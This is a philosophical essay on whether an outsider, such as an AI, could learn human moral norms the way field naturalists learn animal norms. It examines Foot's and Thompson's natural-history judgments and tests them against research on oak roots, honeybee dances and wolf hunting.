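# Could an Outsider Learn Human Norms the Way a Field Naturalist Learns an Animal's?

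## The argument that an outsider could write the natural history of human beings

Neo-Aristotelian naturalism is the view in moral philosophy that moral goodness in people is the same kind of goodness as soundness in other living things. A wolf is sound or defective by the standard of how wolves live, and on this view a human being is good or bad by the standard of how human beings live. The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1920–2010) gave the best-known statement of the position in *Natural Goodness* (2001). Rosalind Hursthouse developed a more detailed version in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999).

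A person doesn't have to be a wolf to know that a lame wolf is defective. People who study wolves, bees and oak trees learn to tell a healthy specimen from a damaged one by watching how the organism feeds, reproduces and dies. If moral norms belong to human beings in the way that a sound gait belongs to wolves, it may seem that an inquirer who is not human, most obviously an AI today, could learn them in the same way.

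### "Good" and the noun it goes with

The theory starts from a grammatical distinction that Peter Geach drew in *Good and Evil* (1956) between predicative and attributive adjectives. "Red" is predicative because "red car" splits into two pieces of information, that the thing is red and that it is a car. If one observer can see the colour of a distant object, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. "Good" is attributive, which means that its standard depends on the noun it describes. The two observers could not discover a good car by pooling information in this way, because nobody can tell that a thing is good before knowing what it is. "Big" is also attributive, so a big flea is not a big animal. Similarly, a good tennis stroke need not be a good human act.

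"Good" can have the same meaning when applied to different nouns, even if the features that make things good differ. Geach compared it with "the square of". You multiply each number by a different number to get its square, but the phrase is unambiguous and each number has exactly one square. Similarly, good knives and good stomachs have different features, but someone who knows what a knife is can work out what a good one is like.

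Geach's examples also imply that an outsider can judge things without liking them, but must understand what kind of things they are. He imagined a person who cares nothing for cricket but fully understands how the game works, and held that this person could say what a good batting wicket is, whatever cricket fans like. His opponents at Oxford thought that "good" serves mainly to commend, so the indifferent observer could only report what the fans would commend. Geach also held that someone who does not know what a hygrometer is for does not really know what "hygrometer" means, and so does not know what a good hygrometer is.

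It is difficult to say what standard the noun "human being" sets. Geach admitted that the step from "man" to "good man" is much harder than the others. He thought it possible but did not try to take it in that paper. He also distinguished describing something as good from influencing whoever hears the description. Calling something a good knife influences only a person who wants a knife, while calling something a good human action influences people because no person can avoid choosing how to act. An outsider is not choosing a human way of acting, so it might know the standard perfectly well without having that reason to follow it. The outsider argument concerns only whether it could know the standard.

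### Foot's comparison with plants and animals

Foot argued that living things have standards of their own that depend on nobody's purposes, unlike a knife, whose standard is set by what people use it for. She told Rick Lewis, in the interview *Philippa Foot*, that she had once begun a lecture by saying that moral philosophy should start with plants. An owl has defective eyes if it cannot see in the dark, but a person does not. A gull's ears have to pick out its own chick among thousands on a cliff face, and human ears do not have to be that good. A lioness that neglects her cubs lacks the instincts she should have. A river has seasons much as a plant does, but it can be defective only from someone else's point of view, such as that of a farmer who wants to irrigate. Foot held that human beings need courage as an oak needs roots, and that vice is a natural defect, a defect of the will.

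A standard of this sort covers more than an animal's care for itself. If it didn't, the comparison could hardly extend to morality. Levy (2009) argues that Foot's theory cannot ground the virtues, but accepts that there is something wrong with a honeybee that does not dance to direct the hive to food, or a wolf that lets the rest of the pack hunt for it, even if neither suffers as a result.

Foot claimed that judgments about plants, animals and people share a structure. According to Lott's *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* (2018), Foot first planned to call her book *The Grammar of Goodness*, and by "grammar" she meant the logical connections among judgments of a certain class. She did not think that we can learn what is good in people from what is good in wolves. She also did not think that moral goodness comes down to surviving and reproducing, a misreading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of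 Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) warns against.

The comparison is most ambitious when it extends to practical reason, the capacity to act on what one takes to be reasons and to question those reasons. Foot treated this capacity as a faculty like sight or memory. *The Representation of Life*, by her former student Michael Thompson, illustrates the idea with a house cat that cannot see a tomato ripening. The cat's eyes are fine, but a human being with the same eyesight would have a defect. If practical reason is like sight in this respect, other kinds of reasoning animal might have different standards of irrationality, a consequence Thompson accepts. An outsider, however intelligent, might then be unable to work out human morality just by reasoning well, because its standards of good reasoning might not be the human ones. It would have to learn the human standards by studying human beings.

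### Hursthouse's version

Copp and Sobel (2004) explain in their critical review, *Morality and Virtue*, that Hursthouse built on Foot's work before *Natural Goodness* came out, when most of that work was unpublished. Hursthouse hopes to validate beliefs about which character traits are virtues by appealing to human nature. She describes how specialists judge animals by how well their parts, bodily operations, actions, and emotions and desires serve certain ends. For a social animal such as the wolf, there are four ends: the individual's survival, the continuance of the species, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. She applies the same scheme to people, but adds what they do for reasons to the things being judged. Copp and Sobel call this strategy a "grand analogy" because it first explains goodness in simpler living things and then applies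 the lesson to people.

She wants to show why it is rational to act on the considerations that move a just or kind person, such as "I promised her" or "You need this more than I do". As Settegast points out in *Good Reasons and Natural Ends*, she does not try to deduce the virtues from a neutral scientific account of the human animal.

### The argument step by step

Neither philosopher concludes that an outsider could learn human norms by watching people, and both deny that empirical observation would be enough. Their theory nevertheless supplies most of what such an argument needs:

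1. People write natural histories of species to which they do not belong.
2. These natural histories supply norms, by which an individual counts as a sound or a defective member of its species.
3. Human beings are a life form.
4. Moral norms are among the natural norms of that life form.
5. No relevant difference blocks the same kind of inquiry into human beings by someone who is not one.
6. So an outsider could write the natural history of human beings and learn moral norms from it.

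Nobody disputes premise 1. Premise 2 rests on a claim about the logic of statements like "the bobcat breeds in spring", which can be true even if some bobcats don't. Premise 3 goes beyond school biology, because a life form, in Foot and Thompson's sense, is a characteristic way of living rather than a gene pool or a branch of an evolutionary tree. People live in so many ways that one may fairly ask whether there is a characteristic human one. Premise 4 is the central thesis of neo-Aristotelian naturalism. A critic can accept everything Foot wrote about owls without accepting premise 4. Thompson's *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness* allows for this partial agreement by separating her theory into logical, local and substantive levels, each depending on the one before.

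The outsider argument depends mostly on premise 5, as a comparison with a related argument shows. Moosavi's *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection* reconstructs the neo-Aristotelian position as a "Simple Argument": norms of natural goodness are natural, and moral norms are instances of them in human beings, so moral norms are natural. That conclusion is about what moral norms are. The outsider argument goes on to a conclusion about who can discover them, which doesn't follow from their being natural. Even if a norm were as natural as the length of an owl's wing, everyone who had not grown up living by it might fail to discover it.

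The phrase "the same kind of inquiry" can also be read in two ways. On a strict reading, it means establishing a norm from observed behaviour alone ("reading off"), without already relying on a view about how the creature ought to live. On a looser reading, the outsider may also ask people for their reasons and learn from them how to tell a good reason from a bad one. The looser reading makes premise 5 much easier to believe, but it also makes the inquiry less like what a naturalist does with wolves.

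### Three ways of being an outsider

An inquirer can be an outsider to human life in at least three ways, and premise 5 might hold for one but not another.

The most familiar way to be an outsider is to belong to a different species, as a naturalist studying wolves does and an intelligent animal from another planet studying us would. What naturalists have learned about other species is strong evidence that this difference alone is no great obstacle to writing a species' natural history.

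An outsider that is not a living thing is even further removed from human beings. In Lewis's interview, Foot set artifacts aside as a bit like living things and a bit unlike them, and she agreed that they have no interests. An AI, as an artifact, would then have no flourishing of its own. It is hard to say whether that would hamper it in judging the flourishing of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thompson holds that an observer must have some idea of what normally nourishes an animal's kind even to see that the animal is eating, rather than merely taking in material that happens to keep it going. The successful naturalists in premise 1 were all animals that eat, and their success cannot settle whether this gave them a head start.

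Finally, an inquirer may not share the ethical outlook of those it studies, meaning the beliefs about good reasons and about how human life goes that a person acquires through upbringing. Human beings can be outsiders to one another in this respect. Settegast recounts one of Hursthouse's examples, in which an honest person thinks that lies destroy trust and that genuine friendship requires it, while an immoralist thinks that most people are easy to fool and that true friendship is a myth. They may hold these different views even though they have watched the same neighbours for forty years.

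Human naturalists are outsiders to wolves only by species. Both are alive, and wolves have no ethical outlook for a naturalist to share. An AI studying people belongs to no animal species, is not alive, and may not share their ethical outlook, although one that has learned from human writing has at least encountered that outlook in great detail. The success of field biology therefore supports premise 5 for differences in species, but provides no evidence about observers that are not alive or do not share the ethical outlook of those they study.

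### Two replies

One reply is that nobody can learn a reasoning animal's norms by observing what it does. Wolves cannot ask whether to hunt in a pack, but people can question any way of living and change it, so a record of how people live does not establish how they should live. According to Settegast, Hursthouse therefore denies that "observation or statistical analysis" could reveal the facts about human life on which her ethics relies.

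The other reply is that the four ends (survival, reproduction, enjoyment and the good of the group) may not provide a standard for judging people as they do for wolves. Foot held that a person who chooses not to have children need not be choosing badly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that justice may require people to sacrifice their lives. So an outsider who knew exactly how far each human practice served the four ends might still not know how to judge it.

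### If the theory is false

The argument depends on neo-Aristotelian naturalism, which many philosophers reject. R. M. Hare and Charles Pigden, among others, doubt that "good" always works as Geach described. Copp and Sobel doubt that even animals have a single privileged standard of soundness. Others think that moral judgments express attitudes and do not describe anything. On that view, a natural history of human beings could record the attitudes, but there would be no moral facts to learn. Kantians derive morality from rational agency as such, so on their view an outsider who can reason might not need the natural history at all.

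The objection most relevant to the outsider comes from evolutionary biology. Critics such as Elijah Millgram and Chrisoula Andreou argue that if science determines what is natural to human beings, infanticide or a taste for dominance may qualify as readily as justice. Defenders reply that the human way of living is the way of practical reason, which empirical science does not study. Moosavi treats this exchange as a dilemma, since the reply preserves the theory's moral content but leaves it unclear what remains natural about the theory. The outsider faces a similar choice. It can investigate the norms with ordinary science if evolutionary function sets them, but it may then find norms that no decent person would accept. If practical reason sets them, the outsider has to know which human reasons are good ones, a kind of knowledge that naturalists don't need to study wolves.

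## How observation of a species yields a standard for its members

The outsider argument needs natural histories to supply norms, so that someone who knows how wolves live can tell a sound wolf from a defective one. Thompson explained how they could do so in *The Representation of Life*, and Foot drew on his account in her theory of natural goodness. An observer watches individual animals and describes what they do as eating, growing or reproducing. The observer then forms timeless judgments about the kind, links those judgments by "in order that", and finally concludes that some individual is defective. On Thompson's account, the observer needs some grasp of the kind even to describe what the animals do, so the verdict does not come from plain observation alone.

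### Describing what an animal does

Suppose someone watches a shark chase smaller fish, chew them and swallow them, and writes down that it is eating. Thompson imagines a new kind of shark that does all this but lives on plankton, which it filters from the water through structures on its sides. The flesh of the fish never reaches its bloodstream, but turns into a foul brew that the shark sometimes spews out to frighten predators. The movements look just like eating but aren't, because this animal doesn't feed that way.

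Thompson took the underlying idea from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. She used the example of an acorn, which she said nobody can recognise as an acorn without taking in "a wider context". An acorn is a seed because oaks grow from acorns and produce them, and it is still a seed if it rots on the ground. Thompson argues that this wider context is the life form.

His simplest example is cell division. A bacterium reproduces by dividing, but when a cell divides in a California condor, the division is part of the bird's growth or self-maintenance. So a biologist who describes a cell division as reproduction is already relying on a view about how that kind of organism lives.

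Thompson argues that even a close examination of a cell can't always show whether its division is reproduction of a species. DNA would distinguish a bacterium from a condor's cell, but he describes a case in which no such difference exists. Laboratories keep human cells multiplying in vats for years. Suppose that cells exactly like these appeared, by evolution or by accident, in a South American lake whose water had the same character as the solution in the vat. In time the lake would contain a species of one-celled creatures, which would reproduce by dividing. No test on samples could distinguish their divisions from those in the vat, which would not be reproduction of the species.

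Someone who knew where the samples came from would have no such trouble. The example therefore counts only against the idea that examining one individual closely is enough, not against observation in general. Thompson goes further and holds that a perfect physical duplicate of himself, formed by accident in a swamp, would not even be alive. It would have no life form, so nothing would determine whether its limbs were weak arms or mutilated wings. Many readers will find that hard to believe, but they can reject it and still accept the point about cell division.

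### Statements about a kind

The observer next moves from describing one bobcat to describing bobcats as a species. Thompson's model for this is the nature documentary. The film shows one mother with three cubs, while the narrator says that the female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs in spring and nurses them for several weeks. If those cubs die of distemper, the film-maker can honestly film another family for the summer scenes. The same substitution would be fraudulent in a biography of a single bobcat, but the documentary's narrator is describing the species.

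Natural-history judgments have the standard form "The S is F" or "S's are F", where S is a life form and F is something it is, has or does. The wording alone doesn't identify them. "The domestic cat has four legs" is normally about cats in general, but someone who exclaims that the cat has three legs is worried about a particular pet. The judgments are timeless in that a person can truly say in midwinter that the bobcat breeds in spring.

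Thompson holds that a judgment such as "bobcats breed in spring" can be true even if some bobcats don't, so it doesn't mean that all of them do. Likewise, it is true that human beings shed their milk teeth, although some people keep a few and others lose theirs in a street fight, which isn't shedding.

A description of a species' life cycle can be true even if most members don't complete that cycle. The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, yet most mayflies die long before they breed. A biologist who described only what happens to the majority would leave out breeding, and so couldn't explain why there are any mayflies.

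Natural-history judgments also combine in a way that statistics do not:

S's are F.
S's are G.
So S's are both F and G.

A naturalist who has established that bobcats have four legs and that they breed in spring can combine the two statements into one. Statements about most bobcats can't always be combined this way. If six bobcats in ten have undamaged ears and six in ten have all their teeth, as few as two in ten may have both. Combining more and more of the naturalist's statements eventually produces a description so long that no bobcat has ever fit all of it. Thompson accepts this consequence on the grounds that nobody is perfect.

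A more promising suggestion is that the judgment holds "other things being equal", meaning that bobcats do such and such unless something interferes. But this relies on the natural history it should explain, because an observer has to know what counts as interference. A bobcat cub left alone will wither, and a cub whose mother nurses it will grow. Judging by those two facts alone, one could just as well say that cubs naturally wither and that the mother interferes. We don't say this because we already take nursing to be part of how bobcats live. Caterpillars, by contrast, set off and feed on their own, so being left alone does them no harm.

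Appealing to "normal conditions" fails for a related reason. Water is a liquid in conditions that are normal for us, but those conditions are no more normal for water than the ones in which it is ice or steam. If bobcats breed only above a certain altitude, or only after the release of some hormone, those conditions are further facts about bobcats, and stating them adds to the natural history rather than qualifying it.

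The logician Gottlob Frege suggested that "the horse is a four-legged animal" might mean that all properly constituted horses have four legs. If that were right, natural-history judgments would contain a norm, and nobody, including an outsider, could form one without already knowing how horses ought to be. Thompson replies that this "ought" needs narrowing, since in some moods we might also agree that every cockroach ought to die. The claim has to be that a horse ought to have four legs simply as a horse. But this relies on a link between the kind and having four legs, which is what Frege's paraphrase was meant to explain. Thompson concludes that the norm comes from the judgment about the kind, and that the judgment itself is as factual as it looks in a field guide.

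### "In order that"

A natural history is more than a list because its judgments depend on one another. A plant has blossoms of a certain shape in order that certain insects should come and spread its pollen. Thompson distinguishes this from the "in order to" of human intention. A man may step behind a pillar in order to avoid a professor and still be caught. In natural history, "P in order that Q" is true only if P and Q are both true of the kind. The explanation also stays the same from one individual to the next. A student who is dissecting a live frog and asks why its heart is beating will hear that it circulates the blood, and doesn't expect a different answer for the next frog.

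Thompson also denies that such statements are about the past, whether about which traits natural selection favoured or what a creator had in mind. Even if God had made a species so that there would be plenty of pink fur along a certain river, that would not make supplying pink fur part of how the species lives.

Foot thought this account had a gap. "The blue tit has a blue patch on its head" is a true description of the species, but she assumed that the patch plays no part in the bird's life, so a blue tit without it need not be defective. The peacock's bright tail does play a part, because it attracts mates. Foot therefore counted only features that contribute to the life of the species. As Levy sets out Foot's derivation, that life consists, for plants and animals, roughly of self-maintenance and reproduction. Natural-history sentences such as "Deer run swiftly" describe how a species achieves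 these things, and the norms follow from those sentences.

In *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, Moosavi argues that an observer cannot tell from cause and effect alone whether a feature does something for a life. Volcanoes form when magma rises, erupt when pressure builds, and eventually become extinct, and geologists even speak of their life cycle. But volcanoes do not form in order to erupt, and a volcano that never erupts is not a bad one, because nothing in this sequence is good for the volcano. So the observer has to assume that the organism has a good, such as survival, to which its features contribute.

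A trait can help an animal survive without being part of the standard for its species. Moosavi adapts an example of Lott's in which a hunter spares a tiger because the fur on its face reminds him of his mother. The fur saved the tiger's life, but a tiger without such fur is not defective. Running fast is part of the standard because tigers generally run fast and generally catch their prey that way.

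Thompson wanted natural-history judgments to be plainly factual, and Moosavi's version makes them partly evaluative. The volcano example is a good reason for the change. Thompson can't exclude volcanoes on the ground that they aren't alive, because he uses these same judgments to explain what it is to be alive.

### The inference to a defect

The rule that turns a natural history into a standard is short:

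The S is F.
This S is not F.
So this S is defective in that it is not F.

If bobcats as a species nurse their cubs, a mother that does not is defective in that respect, even if every other mother in the valley has stopped nursing too. In practice people use more specific words than "defective", such as "lame" or "blind".

Thompson compares this with a rule for oddness. From "most A's are F" and "this A is not F", we may infer that this A is odd. The behaviour of the majority has "not much" to do with this individual, but Thompson says the life of its kind has "everything" to do with it, because the observer could not have described the individual at all without a view of that life.

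A mayfly eaten by a trout before it can breed does not do what mayflies do, but it has been unlucky and need not have anything wrong with it. A defender of the rule would have to apply it to what the insect is equipped to do rather than to everything that happens to it.

### How different are wolves and people?

Nobody has ever learned the norms of wolves from observed behaviour alone, because a naturalist needs a view of the animal's kind to describe its behaviour. Thompson insists that this view is factual, but he also judges individuals by it, so an observer who has the view already has the standard. If Moosavi is right, the naturalist also needs an assumption about what is good for the animal. One reply to the outsider argument was that nobody can learn a reasoning animal's norms by observing what it does, and it owes some of its appeal to the thought that wolves' norms can be learned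 that way. Since they can't, an outsider's inability to learn human norms from behaviour alone would not show that people are a special case.

This doesn't make natural history impossible or circular, because an observer's first view only has to be good enough to start the inquiry, and observation can correct it if it is wrong. Moosavi mentions someone who at first thinks bats are blind and later learns that they can see. Similarly, someone who took Thompson's plankton-feeding shark for a hunter could discover the mistake by tracing where the flesh goes.

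The two cases still differ, but in their starting assumptions rather than in the way the reply described. The assumptions about a wolf are few, such as that it is good for the animal to find food and to recover from injury, and hardly anyone disputes them. People do dispute the corresponding assumptions about human beings, and Thompson himself denies that a close study of human life could supply them. An outsider would therefore need a source for the right assumptions about people.

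### Competing standards

Even the few assumptions about wolves may involve a hidden choice of standard. Copp and Sobel point out that different specialists evaluate animals differently, and each can claim to judge the animal as a member of its kind rather than by its usefulness to us.

Some animals give a loud alarm call when they see a predator, which warns the others and puts the caller at risk. A vet who cared about animals as a doctor cares about patients would presumably disapprove of calling. Hursthouse would count it as a good trait because it serves the group. For an evolutionary biologist, an animal functions well when it does what maximizes its expected genetic contribution to later generations, so the verdict would depend on how many close relatives heard the call. A descriptive naturalist might ask only whether animals of this species typically call in their historical range.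 Copp and Sobel use parrots to show that this is a separate standard. Parrots that escape into a new habitat may survive by living differently, and the traits typical of their species may serve them badly there.

A lame wolf does poorly by all these standards, as no doubt do most animals that naturalists call defective. The specialists disagree mainly when what is good for the individual differs from what is good for its relatives or its group. Those cases most resemble moral questions, though they may be rare enough for a field guide to ignore. Learning from biology to recognise sick and injured animals would not teach an outsider how to weigh an individual against its group.

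Copp and Sobel also ask why the species should be the relevant kind, given that an animal belongs to a local herd and a genus as well, and has a particular genotype. Foot says she means the life form, not the biological species, and they suspect she chose it because it gives the closest match to the moral evaluation of people. If so, the animals can't independently support a disputed view of human goodness, since one had to consult that view to decide how to evaluate them. An outsider would be in a worse position still, because it would have to know something about human morality before it could tell which way of judging wolves to imitate.

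Copp and Sobel are not persuaded by Thompson's claim that we cannot think of something as alive without thinking of it as having a life form. Their main complaint, though, is that they can't see how the claim would make the life form important in evaluation. This complaint is fair, because someone might need the idea of a bobcat to recognise nursing and still wonder whether "good for a bobcat" is the verdict that matters.

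### Unusual animals

A further objection is that the theory comes close to treating every difference as a defect. Copp and Sobel imagine a snail whose shell is much stronger than other snails' shells and no heavier. This snail is unusual but not defective. A snail fast enough to outrun one of its predators would not be defective either, although snails characteristically protect themselves by hiding.

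Foot counts only features that do something for an animal's life, and this restriction resolves the problem of the unusual snail's shell. If the relevant judgment is that the snail has a shell that resists predators, the unusual snail satisfies it better than its neighbours do. The example shows that an observer has to know what the shell is for before a textbook description can serve as a standard.

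Moosavi gives a harder case, a goat born without forelegs that the morphologist E. J. Slijper described in 1942. It learned to hop on its hind legs, and its body adapted, with enlarged hind limbs, a curved spine and an unusually large neck. It lived for a year and died in an accident unrelated to its condition. By Thompson's rule the goat was defective, since goats have four legs. Its curved spine would also count as a defect, as it would be in an ordinary goat, even though it helped this one stay upright.

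Moosavi argues that changing the judgment to "goats have at least two legs" would not help, because an ordinary goat that had lost two legs would then count as sound. A defender also cannot easily declare bipedal goats a separate variety based on one animal. The rule excluded the tiger's lucky fur because tigers in general do not have it, and it excludes the goat's useful spine for the same reason.

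A defender could answer that the goat did have a defect and compensated for it. That seems right about the legs. Perhaps the natural history of goats also includes how a growing body adapts to the loss of a limb, in which case the curve in the spine was a sound response to a defect. This saves the rule, but only by making the natural history much less like a field guide entry.

Moosavi, borrowing from the philosopher of biology Denis Walsh, would rather judge each organism by its own pattern of adjustment than by its species. A goal explains the means if, in a range of circumstances, the means would have changed so that the goal was still reached. For example, someone who goes to the market to buy sweet lemons would have gone to another shop if the lemons had been there, while someone who merely noticed them in passing would not. A trait is then good for an organism if it would serve one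 of the organism's goods in this way, and if another of its goods would in turn serve the trait. An outsider could study such adjustments as well as anyone, by watching how an animal copes when something goes wrong. But a pendulum also returns to rest after a push, and rest is not good for a pendulum, so Moosavi still requires the observer to assume some goods at the start.

### Does biology support these judgments?

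Defenders of natural-history judgments usually reply to biological critics that these judgments were never claims of evolutionary biology. One such critic, William FitzPatrick, holds that the ultimate function of an organism's traits is to replicate its genes. Male elephant seals, for example, injure and sometimes kill one another in fights over females. These fights spread the winners' genes but do the seals little good. Moosavi reports that Lott and John Hacker-Wright answer such arguments by distinguishing two notions of function. An evolutionary function explains how a trait arose. A function in Foot's sense is the part a trait now plays in the organism's characteristic life, which may differ from what natural selection favoured.

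The reply answers the simplest version of the objection, because discovering what a trait evolved to do does not by itself refute a judgment about its place in an animal's life. It also partly answers Copp and Sobel, since the evolutionary biologist and the naturalist may be answering different questions. But even if they use different notions of function, one of those notions may not apply to anything. The critic's deeper claim is that a biologist could explain everything about an oak without supposing that the oak has a flourishing of its own.

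Lott and Hacker-Wright object that biologists study living things, and so need the idea of a life form to have a subject at all. Moosavi doubts that this follows. Organic chemistry began as the study of compounds from living things, which chemists thought contained a vital force. When they found that they could obtain the same compounds from other sources, they redefined the field as the chemistry of carbon compounds. Scientists can therefore give up the description of their subject that they started with. Similarly, most people find it natural to think that a moving object needs something to keep it moving, but physicists have found that it doesn't. Lott also suggests that even the concept of a gene presupposes a life form. But if biologists can define genes by their replication and their role in building proteins, it is hard to see why the concept would presuppose one.

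Jay Odenbaugh makes a stronger form of the objection. According to Moosavi, he holds that the only good theory of natural functions with normative force is the one that defines them by their causal history, and he regards Foot's alternative as a form of vitalism. That goes too far if it assumes that a property must reduce to something simpler to be natural. An oak's flourishing, if there is such a thing, is surely as natural as the oak. Whether it exists is an open question, and Moosavi argues that only biology can help answer it.

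The idea that organisms have goods of their own has better prospects in biology than the older critics supposed. FitzPatrick relied on a gene-centred picture of evolution. Some biologists and philosophers of biology have since argued for a picture in which the capacity of whole organisms to adjust and to withstand disturbance explains much of evolution. This might support the idea that organisms have goods of their own, but it would not automatically support Thompson's idea that the standard for each organism comes from its life form. Moosavi's discussion of the two-legged goat draws on Mary Jane West-Eberhard, one of the biologists whose work encouraged this change of view.

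The result matters for human beings because Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, bases the theory's claim to be naturalistic on a continuity between ethics and the rest of nature. That continuity would be in doubt if biologists didn't need the concept of flourishing to study oaks and wolves, though justice would still be a virtue. If they did need it, an outsider could learn from them that living things have a good, but would still have to learn what the human good is from another source.

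## Natural histories of oaks, bees, wolves and people

Several of Foot's examples of natural norms are claims about real species. An oak should have deep, sturdy roots. A bee that finds nectar should let the other bees know where it is, and a wolf that eats from the kill should help with the hunt. Botanists and zoologists have studied all of these, so we can check an outsider's norms against their findings. The norms are mostly right, though each needs some correction. Accurate observation led to the most famous mistake, which was about how wolves live together.

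### Oak roots

Roots feed a tree and keep it standing. An oak is tall and heavy, so Foot concluded that good oak roots are deep and sturdy. John Hare rejects her account of human goodness, but he agrees that we can deduce what makes roots good from what they contribute to the life of the tree, according to the summary of his argument in Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, Section 4.4.2, “Good Roots and Good Wolves”*.

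The word "deep" is less well supported. An oak seedling sends down a taproot, but when foresters dig around mature oaks, or look at ones that a storm has blown over, they usually find most of the roots within a metre or so of the surface, spreading well beyond the branches. How deep the rest go depends a good deal on the soil. People often imagine that a grown oak's roots go as deep as its crown is high.

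An observer who took the "deep" in "deep roots" literally would judge many healthy oaks defective, because a wide, shallow plate of roots can also hold up a heavy tree. The observer can easily correct this mistake by requiring only that an oak's roots anchor and feed it in the soil where it grows. But this mostly describes what roots are for, and someone still has to dig to find out which roots anchor and feed the tree.

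Hare objects that oaks compete with one another, and he thinks a wood contains as many weak trees as strong ones. An oak that performs typically is therefore not necessarily doing well. Thompson could accept this, since he doesn't treat natural-history judgments as reports of typical performance. But one oak's roots may take water from the next, so even with trees we have to choose whether to judge by the individual or by the group.

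### The bee that does not dance

In the 1940s, the Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out what bees' dances indicate. Nobody could have stated the norm for bees before then. As *Neuroethology of the Waggle Dance* explains, a forager that has found good food some way off returns to the hive and runs across the vertical comb, waggling her body, then circles back to the start and repeats the run. The angle between her run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun. A run straight up the comb means the food lies in the direction of the sun, and a run 90 degrees to the left of vertical means it lies 90 degrees to the left of the sun. Longer runs indicate food that is farther away. In the dark hive, the bees that follow a dancer track her with their antennae.

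A match between the dance and the food does not prove that other bees use the information. Sceptics, most prominently the American biologist Adrian Wenner, thought that recruits found the food by smell. They had some reason for doubt, because recruits took longer to arrive than a direct flight should take. *Bees equipped with radar solve waggle dance controversy* (2005) reports that recruits tracked by radar flew directly to the right area, then spent the extra time searching for the exact spot. The researchers also caught recruits as they left the hive and released them up to 250 metres away. These bees flew in the direction that would have taken them from the hive to the food, instead of heading for the food itself, as expected if they were following directions rather than a scent.

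By then almost all biologists already believed von Frisch, as Riley, Greggers and colleagues point out in their radar-tracking paper, *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance* (2005). But biologists still lacked a measurement of how well recruits turn a dance into a flight. Experimenters have since built a robot that performs the dance for a destination they choose. Live bees followed its dances, and radar showed that they used the information when they flew off. So human outsiders can now read a honeybee's directions and even give bees directions of their own.

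The bee dance seems to depend partly on life in the colony, though von Frisch thought that instinct governed most of what bees do, and biologists long took the dance to be entirely innate. *The cognitive side of communication in social insects* describes experiments on bees that were isolated from the colony as soon as they emerged. These bees could dance and indicate where food was, but their dances were more disordered and they made larger errors in direction. Someone who reared bees alone to see their nature free from outside influence would have mistaken a poor dance for the standard one.

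The norm needs more care than Foot gave it, because foragers that come home with food do not always dance. These exceptions, like Thompson's mayflies that never breed, do not make the judgment about the kind false. But a mayfly that never breeds has usually died first, while a bee that does not dance goes on bringing home food, so it isn't obvious that she is failing at anything. What she found may not have been worth reporting, in which case Foot's norm doesn't apply to her.

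Or perhaps there was no one to follow her. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The audience shapes the information content of the honey bee waggle dance*. They trained about 30 foragers from a colony to visit a sugar feeder 500 metres away. Then they used a suction device to remove bees from the "dance floor", the part of the comb where dancers perform, which held about 250 bees at the start. With fewer bees there, returning foragers were less likely to dance, and those that did dance made fewer runs and indicated direction and distance less precisely.

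Removing bees also makes the hive less crowded, which might itself have affected the dancers. So in a second experiment, the team kept the number of bees on the floor the same but replaced some of them with bees less than three days old, which do not follow dances. Foragers again danced less, and when young bees made up most of the crowd, hardly any danced. Their directions also became less precise, though in this experiment their distances did not.

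When few bees are free to follow a dance, the dancer's directions become less precise. Lin and colleagues regard these errors as a side effect of searching for an audience while dancing. The dancers walked farther between runs and kept breaking off and starting again elsewhere, as if they were looking for followers. The team also considered whether vague directions might help the colony by sending the few followers to discover new flowers, but rejected this explanation because a bee could give vague directions without moving around. Measuring the angles more exactly could not have settled the question, since both explanations predict the same scatter.

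The dance also matters more in some places than in others. *Foraging distance distributions reveal how honeybee waggle dance recruitment varies with landscape* decodes the dances of naturally foraging colonies and estimates from the distances how many bees had followed a dance to their food. Only some colonies showed a clear effect of recruitment.

Foot's judgment holds if it means that a forager will dance when she has something worth reporting and bees to report it to. There is nothing wrong with a forager that returns to a dance floor full of three-day-old bees and doesn't dance. *Honey Bee Workers That Are Pollen Stressed as Larvae Become Poor Foragers* provides a more plausible example of a defect. Workers raised in colonies short of pollen indicated the direction of a feeder less precisely than workers raised in colonies with plenty of it. Someone watching the dance floor for an afternoon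 might not be able to tell their errors from those of a healthy bee looking for followers.

### Wolves that hold back

To find out how often real wolves behave like Foot's free rider, an observer has to recognise individual wolves and follow each one through a hunt. MacNulty, Smith and colleagues did this in Yellowstone National Park, where open valleys make wolves unusually easy to watch (*Nonlinear effects of group size on the success of wolves hunting elk*, 2012). They could identify 94 wolves, most of them from five packs, by radio collar, coat or build, and analysed 469 encounters with elk. They divided each hunt into three stages, attacking, selecting one elk and killing it, and noted which wolves took part in each.

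Each additional wolf raised the odds of completing a stage by roughly 45 per cent, up to a group size of about four. Beyond that, extra wolves made no measurable difference, and each individual became less likely to take part. The data are compatible with a threshold anywhere from two to seven wolves, depending on the stage.

MacNulty and colleagues concluded that wolves in large groups were withholding effort, and that some had probably come along just to be nearby when the others made a kill. As groups grew, participation fell fastest at the killing stage, when an elk can kick or trample a wolf, and it fell faster among wolves without pups than among breeding wolves, which had young to feed. The extra wolves did not seem to be getting in each other's way, since success levelled off in much the same way whether the group's hunters were good or bad, and large groups took no longer over a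 successful hunt. Tiredness did not explain the levelling off either, since a wolf that had already attacked or selected an elk that day was more likely than others to do so again.

Wolves seem to hold back less in group hunts when the prey is hard to catch, which matters because Foot's example would be doubtful if they always held back. MacNulty, Tallian and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Group Size on the Success of Wolves Hunting Bison*, applied the same methods to 239 encounters with bison, which are larger than elk and more likely to injure a wolf. They estimated that a lone wolf had about a 1 per cent chance of capturing a bison, compared with 14 per cent for an elk. With bison, success kept rising until the group contained 9 to 13 wolves. The obvious interpretation is that wolves cooperate when the others can't manage without them, but the bison study measured the success of groups,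 not the effort of each wolf.

These findings show that "wolves hunt in packs" is too vague to settle when an individual should exert itself, though they don't excuse Foot's wolf, which never hunts at all. A young wolf that holds back while four good hunters bring down an elk avoids the risk of being kicked and makes no measurable difference to the pack's chances. It could be shirking, or it could be behaving as a sound wolf does when it isn't needed. Biologists define "free riding" as holding back while benefiting from the efforts of others, and a wolf can do that without being defective, even though the term sounds like a criticism.

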